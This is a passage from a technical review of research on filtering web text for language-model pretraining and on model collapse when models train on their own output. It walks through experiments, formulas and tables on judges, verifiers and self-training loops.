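Nobody can run this search on the whole of Common Crawl, so they shrank the problem. From the DCLM pool, 240 trillion tokens of pages crawled before 2023, they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They applied five filters to the smallest sample:

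| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
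| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The smallest model did better when trained on filtered text, with no sign that the unfiltered pool would ever overtake the four looser filters. From 330 million parameters upwards, training on the pool beat all five filters with enough training, and larger models reached this point sooner. The lowest loss from training on the pool was 3.37, a perplexity of about 29, with a model of a billion parameters.

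Fourteen million tokens is very little text for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues also tested the DCLM filter with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave a lower loss. The choice of test text doesn't explain the result either, because they averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a corpus of machine-written texts, all cleaner than the raw crawl, which should have favoured the filters.

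### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately made the pool worse. In one test they added documents of random "words" drawn from a list of 10,000 strings of three to eight letters. In another they added new web pages with each page's words shuffled, up to eight times as much text as the original pool.

Both kinds of junk, random strings and shuffled pages, hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The random strings hurt larger models much less, and the harm was still shrinking as size increased. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the intact text eight to one. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that the two are connected. The benefit disappeared for predictions of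 a document's first word, where a model has no context for judging whether the page is shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues think that a large enough network can process junk in parts that don't interfere with the rest. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks with completely separate inputs. The error caused by limited capacity is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2$$

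where *r* is the number of patterns the model can represent, ρ is the number in the data, and each σ measures how much a pattern matters. If three patterns have strengths 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for one has an extra error of 4 + 1 = 5, a model with room for two has an extra error of 1, and a model with room for three has none. A small model therefore gains when a filter removes patterns it doesn't need, while a large one can learn them all. The proof depends on separate inputs, which is realistic for random strings but not for a false statement that looks just like a true one.

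### How much compute it would take

A larger unfiltered pool needs more training before it beats its filtered version. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool beat RefinedWeb after about one epoch for a pool of 670 million tokens, three for 2 billion and ten for 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, the largest pool never beat its filtered version.

Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. Both estimates came to about 10³⁰ operations. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model of roughly 17 trillion parameters trained for about 40 epochs, and the second a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement between the estimates is encouraging, but both extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens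 to one 24,000 times as large. They also cover only RefinedWeb, not the stricter DCLM filter.

Current training runs are far smaller. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the projected amount. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so pre-training alone used less. Mohri and colleagues cite a higher estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pre-training runs and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, which would still be a tenth of the amount they project.

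The result is also limited evidence about judges, because none of the five filters used a language model as one. A judge with a loose threshold might keep useful text that these filters discard. Ask-LLM's tests can't show whether the result holds for judges, because they fixed the amount of training. A filter can also raise test scores while worsening the loss on good text, as Nait Saada and colleagues found. Mohri and colleagues saw much the same trends on three easy benchmarks as in the loss, but the benchmark results were much noisier.

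### False statements

More compute may make junk harmless, but it can't tell a model which of two contradictory statements is true. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn exactly that. They did not train models on such text, but they did work out when a filter would help. In their simplified model, a filter improves the log-probability of the right answer by

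$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{f}{t}\right)$$

where *p* is the share of the relevant training text that supports the right answer, *t* is the share of this correct text that the filter keeps, and *f* is the share of the incorrect text that it keeps. Suppose a filter keeps half of the correct text and a tenth of the incorrect text. If 60% of the text is correct, the gain is 0.39. If 95% is correct, the gain is only 0.04. A filter that keeps 2% of the correct text and 3% of the incorrect text makes the model worse in both cases.

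To estimate how common false text is, they searched the crawl for pages with keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classify them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. Most pages did neither. False text is probably rarer in exam subjects than on topics such as vaccines or elections, which they did not examine, because few people publish false claims about facts such as the distance to Jupiter.

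### When a judge is worth paying for

If a developer trains on *T* tokens from a supply of *U* and wants no more than four epochs, the filter has to keep at least a share

$$s \ge \frac{T}{4U}$$

A run of 10²⁶ operations would train on about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 100 trillion at 600 tokens per parameter. With the 240-trillion-token pool, the filter would have to keep at least 2% in the first case and 10% in the second, so it could still be strict. The real minimum is higher because web corpora contain many near-copies. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files, so even a single epoch can repeat a lot of text.

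Under such conditions, a language model's judgement seems to help. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a filter that uses FineWeb-Edu's prompt but needs relatively few judgements. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens that the filter selected did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. For a large run, losing the text that the filter discards is a bigger drawback than the compute needed for scoring.

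This drawback is greatest in languages with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a filtered web corpus for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may have only about 100 million tokens. Results are mixed even in Portuguese, which has far more text. In one comparison in *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025), a model trained on educational text for 20 billion tokens scored 0.7 points higher than one trained on unfiltered text for the same number of tokens, but about 0.7 points lower than one trained on unfiltered text for 100 billion. In another comparison, the model trained on educational text scored higher even than the 100-billion-token model.

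A developer who is short of text can use the scores to decide how often to repeat each document instead of which ones to discard. Fang and colleagues tried this with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens from a supply of 280 billion. The Core score was 41.2 when the number of copies rose with the classifier's score, up to five. It was 40.4 when they used five copies of each of the best documents and none of the rest, and 34.1 when they ignored the classifier's scores.

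When false statements are common in the text, more compute doesn't remove the need for a filter. A stop-word rule accepts a page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France as readily as one that names Paris. A language model judge can reject the first page if it has learned the correct answer and is prompted to check accuracy.

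## What happens when models train on their own text

The experiments described so far filtered text written mostly by people. In a self-consumption loop, a model writes some or all of the text that the next model trains on. This often leads to model collapse after several generations. Rare facts drop out by chance because each generation learns from a finite sample. Each generation's mistakes also become part of the next one's training data.

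### How rare facts disappear

Suppose that a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and that a developer draws 1,000 documents at random to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model is trained from scratch on only these documents, it can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

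A fact that survives the first step can still disappear later. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly, a fact that starts out in one document in 1,000 has about a 53% chance of disappearing within two generations, 73% within five and 84% within ten. A fact that starts out in one document in 100 almost always survives the first step, but has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Facts that start out in one document in 1,000 and survive ten generations become, on average, about six times as frequent.

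A filter only removes documents, so even a perfect one can't restore facts that have vanished from the model's output. But it can prevent some losses if the model writes more text than the developer needs. Among 10,000 documents, about ten would contain the fact, and a judge that scored those documents highly could ensure that at least one was among the 1,000 kept.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper proves that simple training loops always reach the late stage. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample from the previous one, eventually only one outcome is left. If each generation fits a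 bell curve to a sample from the previous curve, the curve eventually narrows to a point.

Total collapse, where only one outcome remains, can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected number of generations is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With 1,000 equally common facts and samples of 1,000 documents, total collapse takes thousands of generations, yet about 370 of the facts disappear in the first. With samples as large as the public web, it would take trillions of generations. A larger sample also protects all but the rarest facts. In a corpus of a billion documents, a fact found in only one document has a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation.

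### How errors build up

Losses would occur even if every model learned its training data perfectly, but real models learn imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best version of the network. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks gives a high probability to the empty space between them. The next model is then trained on samples from that space, and nothing in those samples shows that the original data contained none there.

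In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each 64-token passage of the training set for another 64 tokens, then trained the next generation on these continuations. One passage was about the building of medieval parish churches. The first model continued it with text on church architecture that dated the same church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The ninth generation's continuation turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

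The later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability. They also produced a growing amount of text made up of accumulated errors, which the first model would almost never have produced. A perplexity filter could remove much of this erroneous text, but it would also remove rare facts expressed in unusual words, which are the first to be lost when models train repeatedly on their own output.

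The size of the decline varies a lot between models. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares models trained on their own output with controls trained on real text for just as long. It reports that after five generations, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, and 1.46 times the control's for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Two models from different families are too few to show that greater size reduces the decline, and a review by Xie and Hu, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), reports that larger models tend to amplify the problem.

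A judge may also detect the decline late. According to *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), fluency deteriorates last, and text can stay grammatical and confident long after accuracy has begun to fall. A quality score that rewards good style would miss the early loss of accuracy.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the loops above, each generation's text replaces most or all of the earlier text. On the web, old pages mostly remain as new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch, had each one write a new collection of the same size, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both.

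Replacing the original stories with model-written ones raised the loss on the original kind of story in every setting tested. Adding model-written stories to the originals kept the loss level or lowered it. The greater amount of text might explain part of this, so a control experiment used only model-written stories but let their number grow at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories prevented the decline. However, the original stories came from TinyStories, which is an odd stand-in for human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it.

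Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed the loop mathematically for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates new data with fresh noise. If data is replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error. If data accumulates, the noise from generation *i* affects only about one part in *i* of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks with the square of *i*. Relative to the first model's error, the totals after *n* generations are

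$$E_{\text{replace}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 = n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{add}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times the first model's if new data replaces the old, and at most 1.55 times if data accumulates. In the control case, where the supply of data grows but is purely synthetic, the error added by generation *i* shrinks as 1/*i*, so the total error grows logarithmically.

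Developers can't train on a dataset that grows forever, so later studies let the dataset grow but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that the error levelled off in this case too, but it also cites Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, who also worked on the TinyStories experiments, and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers call any loss of performance collapse, while others require errors to grow without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then stayed level. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2023) describes this as collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same result as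 evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Variety can decline even when average performance holds up. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved broad differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) measures variety by how many edits it takes to turn one output into another. In a loop with an expanding dataset, variety fell by about 36% whether 0% or 1% of each generation's new text was real. Larger shares of real text slowed the decline but did not stop it.

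Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, obtained a more encouraging result by counting rare words. He trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous two, on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations of training only on model output, the training text contained 20% as many different rare words as at the start. This figure settled at 49% when 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, and at 86% when half did. A calculation based only on chance in sampling predicted these results to within 3 percentage points, so the random loss of rare words explains nearly the whole effect in such models.

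For OPT-125m, the same calculation overestimated the loss. After ten generations without fresh text, the corpus still had 59% of its rare words, against a predicted 33%. Each generation started from the original pre-trained weights, which apparently let the model supply words that had vanished from the training text. The 37% example assumes a model that starts from scratch, so it doesn't account for this.

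Fresh text also matters because facts change. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them between generations. In one test, 40% of the people moved each time and 30% of the training text was up to date. Models that continued from their predecessors' weights named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on current text. A judge with the same outdated knowledge would probably approve the outdated answers.

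A developer who wants to guarantee a share of human text has to identify it, which is getting harder as machine-written pages spread. Myakala and colleagues argue that accumulation also requires identifying human text. That seems too strong, since nobody sorted the pool in the TinyStories experiment. But that pool started with a complete set of original stories, and a new web crawl isn't guaranteed to include a comparable set.

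A model can also avoid collapse without improving. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a paper on image generators, notes that when loops with a fixed set of real data are stabilised, performance levels off at or below the first generation's.

### Three rounds of self-training with OLMo 2

Most of these experiments used tiny models, while reports of self-improvement usually come from large ones. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) therefore studied larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. Because OLMo 2's original training data is public, they could measure how well each model still predicted it.

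In each round, the current model wrote a billion tokens, and the team continued pre-training the model on that text. The model either wrote without a prompt or continued 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus. After each round, the team tested the new model on six benchmarks covering exam questions, common sense, factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Text written by the model | 7B average | 7B perplexity | 13B average | 13B perplexity |
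|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| No prompt, round 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| No prompt, round 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| No prompt, round 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3-token prompt, round 1 | 59.2 | 11.64 | 64.6 | 9.64 |
| 3-token prompt, round 2 | 58.7 | 11.79 | 64.0 | 9.86 |
| 3-token prompt, round 3 | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
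| 64-token prompt, round 1 | 59.8 | 11.50 | 64.0 | 9.63 |
| 64-token prompt, round 2 | 59.5 | 11.79 | 63.9 | 9.88 |
| 64-token prompt, round 3 | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round, in all six series. The declines are small, at most 2.2 points after three rounds, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Some individual measures did improve in the first round. Without a prompt, the 13B model's perplexity improved, although its benchmark average fell. With 64-token prompts, the 7B model gained slightly on three of the six tests, including half a point on HellaSwag, the common-sense test.

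The team trained the same starting models on a billion tokens of real text to check whether the extra training itself did the damage. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another, although the labels may be swapped. The 13B model stayed at 65.1 to 65.3, compared with 64.5 after training on its own text. The training settings therefore did not cause the damage.

Nakamura and colleagues tested filtering in only one case, the first round of the 7B model without a prompt. They sorted the three billion tokens the model wrote into three equal parts by the model's own perplexity and trained on each part separately. The average was 59.8 with the low-perplexity part, 59.9 with the middle, 59.5 with the high and 59.5 with unfiltered text. The low and middle parts therefore recovered nearly all of the loss caused by training on unfiltered text, but neither beat the starting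 model. The middle part did best, as in Marion and colleagues' experiments on human text. All three parts gave slightly worse perplexity on the original corpus than unfiltered text did.

The team suspected a lack of variety and measured it by how similar the documents in each generated corpus were to one another. Variety mostly fell from round to round but had no consistent relationship with the benchmark scores. They concluded that poor quality was a more likely cause. They based this on a separate comparison, in which GPT-4o read one text by the model and one from the original corpus and chose the better training document. Its prompt listed clarity, coherence, informativeness, naturalness, factuality and freedom from noise.

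GPT-4o preferred the original text to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round, 91% after two and 98% after three. For the 13B model, the figures were 77%, 85% and 90%. Text that began with 64 real tokens did better, with the 7B model's losses rising only from 79% to 84%. Judges had strongly preferred machine writing in the summary experiment by Schaffelder and Gatt, so the preference evidently depends on the kind of text. A model writes much worse without a prompt than when it summarizes a news article.

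GPT-4o could detect the decline far more clearly than the benchmarks did, but the team never used it, or any other judge, as a filter. The 7B model's text won 11% of the comparisons after the first round, which suggests that some of it was worth selecting. If the winning texts were a fair sample of the model's better work, it would have had to write about nine billion tokens to yield a billion of that quality. This was feasible, since writing a billion took less than a day on one server with eight GPUs. After the third round, only 1.4% of its texts won, so the same yield would have taken about 70 billion tokens.

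Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from pipelines in which people supply outside intelligence. Their results support the first claim for these models, but they did not test the second. To do so, they would have needed to add a judge or a better way of generating text and see whether the decline stopped. A filter using GPT-4o would have relied on a much stronger outside judge, so even if it had worked, it would have been weak evidence for self-curation.

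### Could a judge break the loop?

In the discussion section of the Ask-LLM paper, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that judgement might stop the decline. They attribute collapse mainly to a loop in which a model writes likely text more often, and its successor assigns that text an even higher probability. The judges' scores for web documents had almost no correlation with perplexity, so a judge might select text on grounds that the loop doesn't amplify. If the scores were just another measure of likelihood, filtering by them would strengthen the loop.

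To support this, they compared the filters' topic preferences. They used software to sort 500,000 documents from C4 into nine topics, then measured how many standard deviations each filter's scores for a topic were above or below its scores for the rest. The table shows four of the topics. The last column gives the range over the five plain T5 models used as perplexity filters.

| Topic | Flan-T5 Small | Base | Large | XL | XXL | Gemma-7B | Perplexity filters |
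|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.02 | −0.63 | 0.19 | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.52 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Politics and religion | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.09 to −0.04 |
| Business | −0.03 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Medicine | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.04 |

All the T5 models, including the Flan versions, had learned from the same web corpus. The perplexity filters had nearly identical preferences, as expected if they reflected that corpus. The Flan-T5 judges differed widely, both from the perplexity filters and from each other. Sachdeva and colleagues infer that a judge's biases depend more on its instruction tuning and its prompt than on what its original training data made likely. They ask, but do not answer, whether such a filter could interrupt the loop and let models improve themselves.

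The inference is reasonable, but a bias from a different source can still distort the training data. The three largest judges, XL, XXL and Gemma, scored technology pages about half a standard deviation lower than other pages. Suppose that technology makes up 10% of a corpus and that a filter's cutoff passes the top-scoring half of the other pages. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, only about 31% of the technology pages would pass. If each new model then wrote about topics in the proportions it had learned, and the judge kept scoring the same way, technology would shrink to about 1% of the text after five generations, even though the original model didn't assign it a low probability.

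A filter whose scores are unrelated to likelihood avoids serious harm, but it must also select for something useful to do better than random selection. Le tested several filters in the OPT-125m loop, each of which kept half of the generated text. After ten generations, keeping a random half preserved 57% of the rare words, about the same as using no filter. Keeping the half with the highest likelihood under the model preserved only 5%.

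With the simple models trained on Darwin, Le also tried a filter that measured likelihood with a separate model trained on human text that the loop never saw, much like the older practice of keeping pages that look like Wikipedia. After 12 generations, 2% of the rare words were left, compared with 20% without a filter. The filter did worse despite using information from outside the loop, because it used that information to favour text that resembled common text. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them, but it also kept the errors around them, and perplexity on human text grew 12-fold instead of eightfold. A useful filter would have to distinguish rare facts from rare mistakes. Le did not test any filter that prompted a language model to judge the text.

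The Ask-LLM evidence is also a poor fit for this question because it comes from C4, which is mostly human writing. C4 contains badly formatted pages, advertisements and fragments that a judge can reject without knowing much about their subjects. Text from a self-consumption loop is instead output that the model itself was likely to produce. The Llama model that Schaffelder and Gatt tested favoured its own text and assigned it high probability, so judgement and likelihood might correlate on such text even though they don't on C4. Sachdeva and colleagues didn't measure this correlation or the topic preferences on model-written documents, and they didn't train a second-generation model on text that a judge had selected from the first generation's output.

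## What an imperfect judge can and cannot add

Even a judge that makes many mistakes can improve model-written text, because it only has to accept good outputs more often than bad ones. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's outputs is right, and that the judge passes right outputs at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. The share of the kept text that is right is then

$$p' = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

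Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right, and the judge keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 outputs, it keeps 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept text is right. If the judge keeps right and wrong outputs at the same rate, the share stays at 60% no matter how strict it is. For example, keeping a tenth of each would raise the share no more than random sampling would.

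Each pass multiplies the ratio of right to wrong outputs by *t*/*f*, which is 2 in this example. If each new model is right exactly as often as the text it trained on, and the judge's rates don't change, accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% over four rounds. With more rounds, even a mediocre judge could bring accuracy close to 100%.

The weak point is the assumption that *f* stays the same. A judge catches some kinds of error more easily than others, so the errors it misses make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose 60% of the outputs are right, 30% contain errors that the judge passes at a rate of 0.2, and 10% contain errors in the judge's blind spot, which it passes at a rate of 0.8, the same as right answers.

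| | Right | Errors the judge usually catches | Errors in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one pass | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| After two passes | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| After three passes | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| Limit | 86% | 0% | 14% |

Accuracy levels off at 86%. The blind-spot errors make up a larger share of the remaining text, because the judge removed other text and left them in. Real judges' biases, such as a preference for an encyclopedic style, could have this effect, as could a false belief that the judge shares with the model that wrote the text.

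### Random errors and a better verifier

A new model can be more accurate than its training text if the errors in the text are random. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved this for a simple classification task. A generator labels points as belonging to one of two classes, a verifier drops some of the labelled points, and a linear model trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether the generator's error rate is above or below a breakdown point:

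$$q^* = \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

If the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point, the new model classifies every data point as well as any model could, but above it the model learns the exact reverse of the true labels. Rearranging the formula shows that right and wrong labels are equally common in the kept data at the breakdown point. This happens at an error rate of 50% without a filter and 67% with the rates from the first example, 0.8 and 0.4, so with the verifier, the new model could learn the true labels even from a generator that is wrong more often than right.

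The theorem describes errors that can be corrected when most labels are right. If a language model always gives the same wrong date for a battle and the judge accepts it, the text contains no correct date for that battle to offset the error, even if most of the corpus is accurate.

Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. Its most likely answer was within 1% of correct for 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate with the lowest perplexity was that close for only 19.2%. The model could often produce a good answer, but using its own probabilities to choose among the candidates did not help find it.

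The team then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without a verifier, the new models did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as much training data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model trained on 10 million answers overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Such a verifier is very lenient, but it had access to the correct eigenvalues, and its mistakes were random.

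A more realistic experiment used news summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They ranked its summaries separately by word overlap with the human summaries, by perplexity under the same model, and by perplexity under a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries. They then trained new Llama 2 models on the top 12.5, 25 or 50% of each ranking.

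Training on the 12.5% of Llama 2's summaries closest to the human ones gave better results than training on the full set of human summaries. Selecting summaries with Llama 2 itself also produced a better model than the generator, but selecting them with Llama 3 worked about as well as choosing at random. Feng and colleagues think this is because Llama 3's scores were less closely related to what Llama 2 wrote. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates this particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, which the ability to write good summaries doesn't guarantee.

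The result is weaker evidence for self-curation than it seems. Both Llama models selected summaries by low perplexity rather than by rating their quality. The generator had also trained on only an eighth of the articles, while the new models trained on selected summaries of articles from the whole set. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain from self-selection to this new material. In the eigenvalue task, where the model chose among several answers to the same problem, selecting by its own perplexity brought no improvement.

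### How little outside help is enough

The loop needs little outside help if its verifier never makes mistakes. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which the current model writes *k* answers to each question and a perfect check keeps the right ones. An outside source then answers the questions that the model got wrong every time. These outside answers go into the training data unchecked, and only a share β of them has to be right. The next model trains on the accumulated data, and the theory assumes that it reproduces the mixture of answers exactly.

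This works because one right answer from outside can be enough. Once the model has learned to give that answer some of the time, the check can find it among the model's attempts and add more copies to the training data. The theorem says that all but a share ε of the final model's answers will be right, with high probability, after *T* rounds, where

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

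and α is the weight given to the outside answers in each round. If 10% of the outside answers are right, and both α and ε are 0.05, 58 rounds are enough. With 7,000 questions, the model would have to write about 170 answers to each question in every round.

Neither α nor β can be zero. If a model starts out wrong on every question and no right answers come from outside, a perfect check will reject everything it writes. The condition on β is also more demanding than it looks, because the source must correctly answer a share β of the remaining questions, which are the hard ones. Amin and colleagues argue that human helpers could keep up by correcting the improving model's nearly right solutions.

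They tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the short programming tasks of MBPP. The model went through five rounds, except in the row for human-written solutions, which it trained on once.

| Training data | GSM8K test accuracy | MBPP test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
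| All of the model's own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Its right answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its right answers and outside answers to questions it failed | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Its right answers and outside answers to random questions | 42.0% | 33.4% |

Filtering turned a loss into a gain on both GSM8K and MBPP. On GSM8K, the filtered answers were as useful as human solutions, and outside answers gave a further gain. Outside answers made little difference on MBPP, which has only 374 training problems.

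However, the outside source was a copy of the original Gemma model. It made as many as 56,000 attempts at GSM8K problems per round, and the team returned its correct answers. Nearly all the outside information therefore came from the answer key and, for MBPP, from program tests. This result is encouraging for mathematics and code, where such checks exist, but it is little evidence about essays or encyclopedia articles, where a language model would have to replace the answer key.

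### Where repeated filtering ends

With an imperfect verifier, early gains can turn into losses. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this by adding a verifier to a linear-regression loop like the one Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed. The loop first estimates the true coefficients from a small set of real data. In each round, the verifier rejects generated points that lie too far from what its own coefficients predict, and the loop then re-estimates the true coefficients from the remaining points alone.

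Filtering here reduces the random error that came from having little real data, because it removes points far from any plausible value. But it also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's coefficients, which may be wrong. One round helps if the first effect is larger, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and enough synthetic data.

Over many rounds, only the pull matters. If θ with subscript *k* is the estimate after *k* rounds and θ with subscript *c* is the verifier's own set of coefficients, then

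$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

where ρ is less than 1. The noise disappears if the amount of synthetic data keeps growing, so the model ends up with the verifier's coefficients. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 10.5, and each round removes 30% of the distance between the model and the verifier. A model that starts at 9 moves to 9.45, 9.77, 9.99 and 10.14, and eventually to 10.5. Its error almost vanishes after three rounds and then grows to 0.5. A model that starts at 12 improves every round, while one that starts at 10.2 gets worse every round. Without knowing the true value, a developer can't tell when to stop.

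Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a separate network, the verifier, rated most realistic. The best generator had an error score of 21.17, against 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images (lower is better). But that result needed a verifier trained on the same 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or reversed.

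In a text experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters improved over several rounds of training on filtered summaries and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score stayed close to where it started. The verifier again used outside information, because it compared each summary with a human-written one.

Variety is a separate problem. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops like the one that forms when people generate several images, pick a favourite and post it online. The next model then trains on the favourites. They assumed that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule described earlier, extended to more than two options, with *r*(*x*) as the reward, or rating, of output *x*. When the number of options is large, each round changes the model's probabilities according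 to

$$p_{k+1}(x) \propto p_k(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Suppose a model writes formal and chatty articles equally often, and the selector rates formal ones 0.5 higher. Formal articles make up 62% of the output after one round, 92% after five and over 99% after ten. Even a slight preference can nearly eliminate chatty articles, because each round applies it again to the previous round's output.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that such a loop raises the average reward to the highest level the first model could reach, while the variation in reward falls to zero. Only the first model's highest-reward outputs remain. Selection can make a rare kind of output common, but it can't add a kind the first model never produced, just as it can't restore lost facts.

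They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the selector favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. When the selector instead favoured pictures that the classifier labelled confidently, whatever the class, the proportions of the classes still became uneven, presumably because some classes are easier to recognise. A judge that prefers clear, confident writing might similarly favour subjects that are easy to write about clearly.

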